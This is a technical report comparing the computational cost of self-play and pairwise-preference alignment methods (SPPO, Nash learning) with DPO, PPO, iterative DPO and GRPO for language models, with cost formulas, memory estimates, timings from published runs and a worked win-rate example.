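# The computational cost of self-play and pairwise-preference alignment, compared with DPO and PPO

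## What is being compared?

Preference alignment trains a language model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. It comes after pre-training on a very large body of text and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference alignment, a person or another model picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen one more probable.

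The established methods turn preferences between responses into a score and train the model to raise it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does this through reinforcement learning, while direct preference optimization (DPO) does it more directly, without reinforcement learning. A newer family of methods drops the score and treats alignment as a two-player game, training the model to win comparisons against its own responses. These methods can accommodate preferences that no score can express, but they may need many more comparisons and newly generated responses than methods that use a score.

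The model being trained is called the *policy*, written π. It is a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Most methods keep it close to a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference policy* μ. Mathematics and programming are a partly separate case, because a program can often check the answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes how such checks replace the learned reward in training for reasoning. The methods below matter most for tasks where one response is better than another only because somebody prefers it.

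### Two ways to learn from comparisons

Suppose a data set holds many prompts x, each with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The usual way to use them is to fit a *scalar reward model*, which reads a prompt and one response and returns one number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here y ≻ y′ means that a rater prefers y to y′, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes fitting the reward as ordinary classification. The fit minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which makes the observed choices as probable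 as possible.

A *preference model* instead reads the prompt and both responses and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x) directly. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) assume only that swapping the two responses changes the probability from p to 1 − p. They suggest starting with a general language model prompted to choose between two answers, then training it on human choices. A *judge* is a general model instructed to compare or rate responses, often after writing out its reasoning.

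Munos and colleagues also expect a preference model to remain usable from one round of training to the next where a reward model would need refitting, which would reduce the computation needed for the game-based methods. They argue that a reward is an implicit comparison with whatever responses the training data contained, so it shifts when the data shift, while the probability that people prefer y to y′ does not. But the argument is exact only for a perfect model with unlimited data, and they concede that a real preference model will depend on its data too.

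The literature uses these labels loosely. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) call a Bradley–Terry model with a scalar output an "explicit preference model", while this report calls it a scalar reward model. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) call PairRM, a small comparison model, a preference model. A follow-up, *S-SPPO* (2026), calls it a reward model. The relevant difference for cost is whether each model call processes one response or two.

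### Four training methods

**PPO** is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers have traditionally used to maximize a scalar reward. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable, limiting how far any one update can move the policy. The aim is a high average reward at a small distance from the reference policy:

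maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ μ)

The average E runs over prompts and over responses generated by the policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from μ, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to responses on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. PPO must generate text throughout training. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward. Newer related methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drop the value model and instead score a group of responses to each prompt, so self-play is not the only approach that samples many responses per prompt.

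**Offline DPO** starts from the fact that the PPO objective has an exact solution, in which π(y | x) is proportional to μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log[π(y | x)/μ(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels, and the policy can take the reward model's place in the classification loss:

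minimize −E[log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/μ(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/μ(y⁻ | x)])]

DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference policy. It trains on a fixed set of pairs and samples no responses during training. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the scalar reward, which is implicit in the policy. DPO and PPO are not interchangeable in practice. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a three-response example in which a policy can reach the lowest possible DPO loss while assigning probability to a response that the reference policy never generates and that does not appear in the data.

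**Iterative DPO** minimizes the same loss in rounds, each on new pairs. In the standard recipe, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the current policy writes K responses to each prompt, a fitted model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. This repeats for T rounds, and they report that each round usually gets its own 1/T of the prompts. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) uses K = 8 in its experiments, the default of a public code library. Its algorithm goes through the whole prompt set every round, so it generates T times as many responses from the same prompts as it would if they were split across rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) uses a related scheme that adds each round's comparisons to a growing pool.

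**Self-play** changes the target. The policy should do well against whichever opponent is worst for it:

maximize over π the minimum over π′ of E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y from π and y′ from π′

In the *preference game*, each player submits a response, and the player's score is the probability that a rater prefers it, so the two scores add up to one. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Because the game is symmetric, it has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, and no other policy beats that policy more than half the time. In practice, developers also add the KL penalty to this game, and Munos and colleagues prove that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium.

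Nobody can search over all opponents, so the algorithms use one that is readily available. Wu and colleagues train the policy against its version from the previous round. Munos and colleagues train it against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, and replace PPO's reward with the preference probability. The formulation has changed little since. *S-SPPO*, from June 2026, changes the loss but keeps the same game and the same K responses per round.

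Self-play is similar to iterative DPO, since both generate, label and train in a loop. Wu and colleagues point out that the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, a game-theoretic method that Rosset and colleagues published in 2024, runs iterative DPO with the ordinary DPO loss. If self-play beats offline DPO, all of the gain may therefore come from the fresh samples. Iterative DPO is the fairer comparison for finding out what the game itself contributes.

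### A preference that no score can express

Raters comparing three responses to one prompt might prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. Preferences that form a cycle like this are *intransitive*. They can arise even when each rater's own ranking is consistent. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, so two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

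A scalar reward cannot reproduce the 70% cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 70% win rate requires a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So r(A) must exceed r(B), r(B) must exceed r(C), and r(C) must exceed r(A), each by 0.85. Together, these conditions require r(A) to exceed itself by about 2.5, which is impossible. A scalar reward cannot reproduce the cycle with other win rates above 50% either, because no three numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

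A fitted reward model's predictions depend on which comparisons are in the data. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, so PPO gets no signal for choosing among them. With only comparisons of A to B and B to C, the model fits the data perfectly but predicts that raters choose A over C 84% of the time, when they actually do so 30% of the time.

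The game handles the same preferences without trouble. The table gives the win probability of each row against each column.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| always B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| always C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| one third each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C, and the other two fixed choices can be beaten in the same way. The equal mixture wins 50% of the time against every opponent, because it ties each of the three answers and any opponent is a mixture of them. It is the only policy that does so. To avoid losing to A, a policy must play C at least as often as B. To avoid losing to B, it must play A at least as often as C, and to avoid losing to C, it must play B at least as often as A. All three conditions hold only when the frequencies are equal.

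Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the general result that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, which is a ring of three or more responses in which a majority prefers each to the next. They also show that, without the KL penalty, the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when no response beats all the others by majority.

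If preferences contain no cycle, some reward can put the responses in the right order, but Bradley–Terry may still get the probabilities wrong. If raters chose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 70% of the time, the order would be clear, but Bradley–Terry could not fit all three figures, because the first two imply that raters choose A over C 84% of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies when the formula can represent a preference distribution exactly. Richer models can learn cycles in practice. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trained a general preference model and a Bradley–Terry model on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and reports that the general model captured cyclic preferences that the Bradley–Terry model struggles to represent.

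When one response beats all the others and Bradley–Terry holds, the game and the reward favor the same response, so much of the case for the game depends on how often real preferences are cyclic. But Munos and colleagues show that maximizing reward can conflict with maximizing wins even when Bradley–Terry fits perfectly. Suppose the choice is between a policy that always earns a reward of 1 and one that earns 20 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has twice the average reward but loses 66% of the comparisons.

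### Where self-play can cost more

A simple formula locates the extra expense. Let N be the number of prompts in a round, K the number of responses to each, g the cost of writing one response, m the number of comparisons per prompt, c the price of one comparison, and u the cost of updating the policy. Then T rounds cost about

T × [N × (K·g + m·c) + u]

Offline DPO on an existing data set pays u once and nothing else. Self-play can add to the bill in four places:

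1. Comparisons per prompt (m). A response's win rate against a policy is an average over that policy's responses, so estimating it well takes several comparisons, while a scalar reward model scores each response once.
2. The price of each comparison (c). A preference model has two responses to read, and a judge may write a page of reasoning before its verdict.
3. Fresh sampling (K·g). The policy must write the responses it competes with. PPO and iterative DPO also pay for this.
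4. The number of rounds (T). Each update changes the opponent, so the old comparisons gradually stop describing the current game.

The formula excludes the earlier work of training the reward or preference model and collecting the pairs for offline DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' outline of DPO, the first step is to sample two responses to every prompt and have people label them. Offline DPO looks so cheap partly because its users generally download pairs that someone else paid to collect.

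### Units of cost

Researchers report these costs in four units that can't be converted exactly into one another. *Floating-point operations* (FLOPs) measure the amount of arithmetic, regardless of hardware. *GPU-hours* are the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they are in use. *Wall-clock time* is the time from start to finish. Eight processors working for ten hours use 80 GPU-hours, and sixteen might use the same 80 but finish in five hours. *Paid queries* are calls to a commercial model, which are billed to the trainer and use none of the trainer's own processors.

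FLOPs suit a comparison of algorithms, but anyone with a budget will care more about time. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) notes that time is proportional to money on rented hardware. FLOPs and time can diverge because, as *The Framework Tax* (2023) explains, an operation count ignores how far the operations can run in parallel. A policy generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it, while a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished response together. The same number of operations therefore usually takes longer in generation than in scoring, so comparing methods by FLOPs tends to make those that generate the most look faster than they are.

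Paid queries also distort the comparison. According to Wu and colleagues, Direct Nash Optimization used GPT-4 both to judge responses and to supply some of them, whereas their own method relied on PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters. GPU-hours alone would miss most of that difference. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) shows that changing the cost indicator can reverse the ranking of two models, and warns that reporting only the favourable indicators can mislead, even unintentionally.

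The comparison also needs a measure of quality. Papers in this area often use the *length-controlled win rate* on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a fixed opponent, adjusted for answer length. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the opponent.

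## What do DPO and PPO cost?

PPO generates responses, scores them and updates the policy at every step. Offline DPO skips generation, and for scoring it needs only a forward pass through the reference policy.

### The cost formula

A model processes a token by multiplying its parameters by other numbers and adding up the products. That makes about two operations per parameter for every token in a *forward pass*, the ordinary run of the model over a text. Training also needs a *backward pass*, which computes how each parameter should change. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, put the backward pass at about twice the cost of the forward pass, so training on a token takes about six operations per parameter. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses the same figures to compare training methods. For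 a policy with W parameters and a scoring model with R parameters:

operations ≈ 2W × (tokens generated) + 2R × (tokens scored) + 6W × (tokens trained on)

If several models score a response, each adds its own middle term. In the examples below, every model has W parameters, and a prompt and its response together have L tokens. Reading a response takes 2WL operations, and training on it takes 6WL. Writing it also takes about 2WL, because the model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory (the *key-value cache*) and so processes each token only once.

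The formula leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it, and that part grows with the length of the text. For a model 4,096 units wide with standard proportions, Besta and colleagues' fuller expressions imply that it adds about 2% to a forward pass at 1,000 tokens and about 65% at 32,000. The short formula is therefore more accurate for chat responses than for long reasoning traces.

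### One step of DPO and one of PPO

In a step of offline DPO, the policy and the reference policy each compute the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. The DPO loss combines these four numbers, and a backward pass updates the policy. Training the policy on the two responses takes 12WL of compute and the reference policy's two forward passes take 4WL, for a total of 16WL per pair.

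The pairs and the reference policy stay fixed during training, so a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference. Over three passes through the data, this reduces the compute per pair from 48WL to 40WL. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly lists the reference pass as an optional addition to the six operations per parameter and token. Some variants of DPO, including SimPO and ORPO, don't use a reference policy.

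A step of PPO has more parts:

1. The policy writes a response (2WL).
2. The reward model, the reference policy and the value model each read it (6WL).
3. The algorithm works out an *advantage* for each token, which measures how far the outcome exceeded what the value model expected. This takes almost no computation.
4. The policy and the value model both train on the response (12WL).

The total is 20WL per response. PPO can reuse a batch for several training passes, and four passes raise the total to 56WL.

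### Memory

In a common set-up, a parameter in training takes up 16 bytes of memory, compared with two for a frozen parameter. Of the 16 bytes, two hold the parameter itself, two hold its gradient (the output of the backward pass), and twelve are for the optimizer, the routine that updates the parameter. The optimizer keeps a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages.

For models with 7 billion parameters, offline DPO needs 112 GB of memory for the policy and 14 GB for the reference, or 126 GB in all. PPO trains two models and keeps two frozen ones, which takes 252 GB. Both also need memory for *activations*, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses, and PPO needs memory for the key-value cache. By Besta and colleagues' formula, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so 64 responses of 1,000 tokens would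 fill about 34 GB. Many newer models use designs that shrink this cache.

Even DPO on a 7B model does not fit in the 80 GB of memory on an H100, a processor widely used for training, without some way to reduce memory use. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) ran DPO on a single H100 using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. Three passes through the data took an estimated 32.6 hours, against 11.0 hours for supervised fine-tuning. If both methods processed the same number of examples, the formula predicts a ratio of 16 to 6, or 2.7, close to the observed 3.0.

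### Why generation takes so long

The formula predicts relative training time much less accurately when one of the methods has to generate text. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model both ways on about 61,000 preference pairs. DPO went through the pairs three times, for a total of 48WL per pair. PPO used 20WL to write and train on one response per prompt, and 12WL to fit its reward model. Its total of 32WL is a third lower than DPO's. But DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took three days on a 256-size pod of Google's TPUv3 processors. PPO's responses would have to be about nineteen times as long as those in the pairs to explain the difference. Ivison and colleagues used pods of two sizes and do not specify which one ran DPO. If DPO ran on the smaller one, the gap in processor time is twice as wide.

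Generation took up more than 95% of the PPO run. To add one token to a response, a processor must load all the model's parameters from memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. In training, it can load the parameters once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the repeated loading of parameters and caches during generation as the main limit on its speed.

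Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Olmo 3* while building a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI. In a two-hour test on A100 processors, generation used about 1% of the hardware's arithmetic capacity and 43% of its memory bandwidth, even after engineering work had more than tripled its speed. Pre-training their 7B model used about 43% of arithmetic capacity. At those rates, generating a token takes about fourteen times as long as training on it, despite needing a third of the operations. The comparison is rough because the pre-training ran on newer H100s.

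Generating many responses together takes less time per response because each load of the parameters serves all of them. When Ivison and colleagues raised the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512, the PPO run took 12 hours instead of 60, with the same number of responses and updates. Including the ten hours for the reward model, PPO then took about two and a half times as long as DPO, down from about eight times with the original settings. The average benchmark score dropped from 61.7 to 61.1. With larger batches, the policy has already changed by the time it trains on the last responses. Ivison and colleagues kept the slower setting for their other experiments.

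Generation also tends to take a larger share of reinforcement-learning time when responses are longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that it took 84% of the time for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model when responses were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two stages of reinforcement learning for a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. In the first stage, generation took 23% of the time and training took 41%. In the second, the model wrote longer reasoning and generation rose to 87%.

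A few very long responses can delay everything else. Responses in that second stage averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some ran to the limit of 16,384, and waiting for those took most of the time. Ettinger and colleagues calculate that if each processor had to finish a whole batch before starting another, up to 54% of their generation capacity would have been wasted. They instead start a new response as soon as one ends.

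*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives indicative times for one PPO step on a 70-billion-parameter model using 64 processors. Generating 128 responses of 512 tokens takes 30–45 seconds, reward scoring takes 5–8 seconds, running the reference policy takes 4–6 seconds, and the policy's four training passes take 8–12 seconds. The training passes involve twelve times as many operations as generation but take about a quarter of the time.

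### Generating and training at the same time

In the simplest setup, the processors that train the policy wait for new responses, and the processors that generate responses wait for the updated policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), following work by Noukhovitch and colleagues, contrasts this with asynchronous training, in which one group of processors generates responses while another trains on earlier ones.

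Ettinger and colleagues used this arrangement for Olmo 3. A typical step in one of their main runs took 1,000 seconds of generation and 125 of training. Overlapping the two keeps training from adding to the total time, but each step still takes as long as generation does. For their 32B model, they gave 20 machines to generation and 8 to training, and estimate that generation used about five times as much computation as training, accounting for idle time on the training machines. For the 7B model, they estimate about fourteen times as much.

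Sending new parameters to the generating machines mid-response gave the biggest single speedup. Together with other improvements, it cut a 7B run from about 15 days to 6, with similar results.

The drawback is that the policy learns from responses that an older version wrote. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each response by how much more or less probable it has become. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that when responses are very old, a few get weights so large that they dominate the update. They kept training stable with a lag of 128 updates by lowering the learning rate when this happens and adjusting the baseline against which rewards are measured. Asynchronous training saves time by using older data, but it doesn't change the number of operations per response.

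### What GRPO and RLOO save

GRPO and similar methods replace the value model with a comparison between each response's reward and the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the good ones an advantage of 0.67 and the bad ones −0.67, while GRPO gives them 1 and −1.

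Removing the value model saves one reading and one training pass per response, which reduces compute from 20WL to 12WL. It also reduces the memory for 7B models from 252 GB to 140 GB. If a program checks the answers, the reward model isn't needed either, and compute falls to 10WL. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, computing the rewards took about eleven seconds over 150 steps.

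The saving is per response, and these methods need several responses per prompt. With K = 8, GRPO uses 96WL of compute per prompt, while PPO with one response uses 20WL. The extra responses also provide more training data, so a fair comparison would hold the total number of responses constant.

GRPO's saving in time is likely to be smaller than its saving in operations. Besta and colleagues point out that GRPO keeps PPO's main bottleneck, token-by-token generation. If generation takes 80% of a step, removing the value model can only shorten the other 20%. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that GRPO cannot use any response in a group until the slowest one finishes. Besta and colleagues also credit the value model with steadier updates and a better indication of which tokens earned the reward, and they cite recent reasoning systems that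 have returned to PPO.

*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) profiled GRPO on a 7B model with eight H200 GPUs and 16 responses per prompt. Extrapolating from 100 steps, a full run would take an estimated 152 GPU-hours, or about 1.2 GPU-seconds per response. Peak memory was 89 GiB per GPU, or about 710 GiB in total. That is several times what the models' parameters and optimizer should need, so activations, caches and working copies probably account for most of it.

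At the same K, a self-play method generates no more than GRPO, so any extra compute must come from the comparisons or from additional rounds.

### What iterative DPO adds

Each round of iterative DPO adds sampling and scoring to the ordinary DPO update. For each prompt, sampling K responses takes 2K·WL of compute, scoring them takes another 2K·WL, and training on one pair takes 16WL. With K = 8, the total is 48WL, three times the compute of one pass of offline DPO. GRPO with the same K takes twice as much compute as iterative DPO because it trains on all eight responses instead of two.

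The table compares the methods for one pass, with all models the same size. The memory column includes parameters, gradients and optimizer state for 7B models, but not activations or caches.

| Method | Operations per prompt | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, one pair | 16WL | 126 GB |
| PPO, one response | 20WL | 252 GB |
| Iterative DPO, K = 8, per round | 48WL | 126 GB |
| GRPO or RLOO, K = 8 | 96WL | 140 GB |

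Iterative DPO needs no more memory for training than offline DPO because its stages run one after another. The policy can generate all the responses for a round in large batches, and the reward model can then score them. Unloading both models frees their memory for training. However, later updates in a round use responses from an earlier version of the policy.

Generation still tends to take the largest share of the compute. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) timed DPO with fresh samples on eight A100s, generating images rather than text. The basic run took 2.99 hours. Doubling the sampling raised this to 5.33 hours, and tripling it raised it to 7.66. Each increase added about 2.3 hours, so only about 0.7 hours of the basic run did not depend on the amount of sampling.

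*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account for text. They ran six rounds on a 7B mathematics model, using 8,000 problems and pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. On four A800 processors, each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training. The whole run took about a day, and they estimate it would take about three days on a single 80 GB processor. By the 16-byte count, the training would not fit on one such processor, so a single-processor run would have to store some of the numbers less precisely or move some of them off the processor.

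They compare the result with two reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model and used the same number of problems:

| Run | Hardware and time | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 4 A800s, under a day | 72–84 | 48.2 |
| PURE-VR | 8 A100s, one day | 192 | 47.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 32 H100s, 1.5 days | 1,152 | 48.8 |

The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the starting model scored 32.0. The three results are effectively tied, because one benchmark has only 30 problems, and solving one more of them would raise the average by 0.7 points.

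Iterative DPO used the fewest GPU-hours of the three, less than half as many as PURE-VR and about a fifteenth as many as SimpleRL-Zero, which also ran on faster GPUs (H100s). The two reinforcement-learning runs differ by a factor of six in GPU-hours for similar scores, so much of the larger gap probably reflects how each team set up its run. Tu and colleagues warn that DPO may explore too little to keep improving in longer training. They could check every answer against a known solution, so their GPU-hours don't include running a preference model or judge.

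### Larger training runs

The timings by Ivison and colleagues compare DPO directly with PPO, but they date from 2024 and used hardware that was already old. More recent accounts of whole training pipelines mostly describe DPO or a similar method followed by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, often without a value model. These accounts show how much compute developers use for each stage, but the stages serve different purposes.

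For *CantoneseLLM v2*, the main reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts. Continued pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization together took 327 GPU-hours.

The difference is wider for Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates for DPO, with 64 H100s for each, and the full set took about 18 hours, so a single DPO run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement-learning run took about five days. The team later continued it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, and this continuation used about 113,000 GPU-hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that they use elsewhere, the DPO run cost at most $2,300 and the continuation about $226,000.

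Much of that hundredfold difference comes from the length of the responses, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and from extending training by three weeks. The DPO figure also excludes generating the responses used for training. An existing 32-billion-parameter model generated the chosen responses, and an existing 0.6-billion-parameter model generated the rejected ones.

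## Why does self-play need so many comparisons per prompt?

Self-play requires an estimate of each response's win rate against the current policy. The usual method is to sample several responses and compare each with all the others, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses.

### The update

Wu and colleagues base their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), on the *multiplicative-weights update*, an established algorithm for solving two-player games. If πₜ is the policy in round t, the policy in the next round is

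πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) · exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ | x))

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", P(y ≻ πₜ | x) is the response's win rate against the current policy, and η sets the step size. With η = 1, if one response wins 70% of its comparisons and another wins 30%, the step multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

This update is the exact solution of the PPO objective with the win rate in place of the reward and the previous round's policy, πₜ, in place of the reference policy. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) presents the update as maximizing the win rate over πₜ with a KL penalty for moving away from πₜ.

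The win rate is an average over opponents y′ that the policy itself writes:

P(y ≻ πₜ | x) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y′ from πₜ

A response's win rate against the current policy therefore changes as the policy changes. In the cyclic preferences from the first section, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If the policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, A wins 50% of its comparisons, B wins 45% and C wins 55%, so the update makes C more common. Once the policy answers C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, A's win rate falls to 45% and B's rises to 55%. A scalar reward for each response would be the same under both policies.

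### From samples to comparisons

With three possible responses, anyone can compute these averages exactly. A language model can write far too many responses to list, so SPPO estimates the win rates from a sample. In each round, it goes through these steps for every prompt:

1. The current policy writes K responses. Wu and colleagues use K = 5, and sample at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, so the responses follow the policy's own probabilities.
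2. The preference model PairRM compares every response with every other, which fills a K-by-K table of win probabilities.
3. The average of each row gives that response's estimated win rate, P̂.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest PairRM scores become the winner and the loser. The others take no further part in training.
5. Training fits the change in each chosen response's log-probability to its estimated win rate minus one half:

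minimize E[(log[π(y | x)/πₜ(y | x)] − η(P̂ − ½))²]

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses because each response is both a candidate whose win rate the algorithm estimates and an opponent for the other candidates. A developer could sample a separate set of opponents, but that would take more compute. Five candidates and five separate opponents require ten responses and 25 comparisons, while five responses compared with each other require only ten comparisons.

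A Bradley–Terry reward model needs only K calls for K responses, because the differences between the K scores determine every pairwise probability. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, knowing nine of the ten pairwise probabilities for five responses does not determine the tenth. The extra comparisons are therefore needed to allow for cycles and other patterns that a scalar reward can't represent.

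PairRM also can't share work between comparisons, because it reads the prompt and both responses as a single text. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced this ranking method in *LLM-Blender*. They argue that good models often give answers of similar quality, and that a ranker can detect small differences better when it sees both answers together. But how the model processes one response then depends on the other, so each new pairing requires a new pass.

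Jiang and colleagues note that PairRM's output may change when the two responses swap places. They shuffle the order during training to reduce this effect. When ranking, they run every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of passes for K responses from K(K − 1)/2 to K(K − 1).

| Responses per prompt (K) | Comparisons, one order | Comparisons, both orders | Scalar reward calls |
|---|---|---|---|
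| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 240 | 16 |

With K = 5 responses per prompt, comparing every pair in both orders takes four times as many calls as scoring each response with a scalar reward. With K = 16, it takes fifteen times as many. Going from 8 responses to 16 doubles the compute for generation but more than quadruples the number of comparisons. Jiang and colleagues warn that this quadratic growth can be a burden, and offer a shortcut that finds the best response in K − 1 comparisons but doesn't give every win rate.

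Wu and colleagues divided about 60,000 prompts among three rounds. Five responses per prompt form ten pairs, which makes about 600,000 pairs in total, or 1.2 million passes if each pair is scored in both orders. A scalar reward model would have needed about 300,000 calls to score the same responses.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy has written five responses to a prompt, and the preference model has compared every pair. Each entry below is the probability that the response in the row beats the response in the column, except in the last column, which gives the training target for η = 1.

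| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Win rate P̂ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| Response 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| Response 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Response 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| Response 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

The ten entries above the diagonal require ten comparisons, or twenty if the developer averages both orders of each pair. Each entry below the diagonal is 1 minus the matching entry above it.

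Response 1 has the highest win rate, even though it usually loses to response 5, and response 4 has the lowest, so SPPO trains on those two. The targets correspond to multiplying the probability of response 1 by e^0.12, or about 1.13, and that of response 4 by about 0.89. No scalar reward could reproduce the table because the preferences contain a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 5, and 5 beats 1.

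The diagonal entries are all 0.5 because a response ties with itself. SPPO's formula includes them in the average, which pulls every win rate towards one half. Response 1 averages 0.65 against its four actual opponents, but 0.62 when its diagonal entry is included. This shrinks all the targets by a fifth, which a developer could undo by raising η.

### Why the targets subtract one half

The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so the multiplicative-weights update has to divide by a normalizing term:

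Z(x) = E[exp(η P(y ≻ πₜ | x))], with y from πₜ

The exact target for a response is then η P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − log Z(x). Wu and colleagues describe estimating Z(x) by sampling B new responses and comparing each with the K existing ones, which adds about K × B comparisons. If K and B are both 5, each prompt needs five more responses and 25 more comparisons, on top of the ten or twenty comparisons in the original table.

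Replacing log Z with the constant η/2 avoids this computation. The target becomes η(P̂ − ½), so a response that wins exactly half its comparisons keeps its probability. The justification for the constant is a case in which each comparison is equally likely to be a certain win or a certain loss. With many opponents, every response's win rate then approaches one half, and log Z approaches η/2.

When win rates differ, log Z is always larger than η/2, by an amount that depends on η. The five win rates in the worked example give an estimate of 0.504 for η = 1, where η/2 is 0.5. For η = 10 the estimate is 5.37 instead of 5, so using η/2 sets the target for response 1 at 1.20 when the better value is 0.83. These estimates needed no further comparisons, which suggests that a developer could correct the constant with little extra computation, although the correction would be as noisy as the win rates.

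Wu and colleagues also justify the constant by showing that SPPO resembles policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that includes PPO. In these methods, subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average direction of the update, as long as the responses come from the policy being trained. SPPO meets this condition only at the start of each round, because it trains on stored responses after that, and it keeps only two of the five responses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the constant helps reduce noise only when it is close to the true value.

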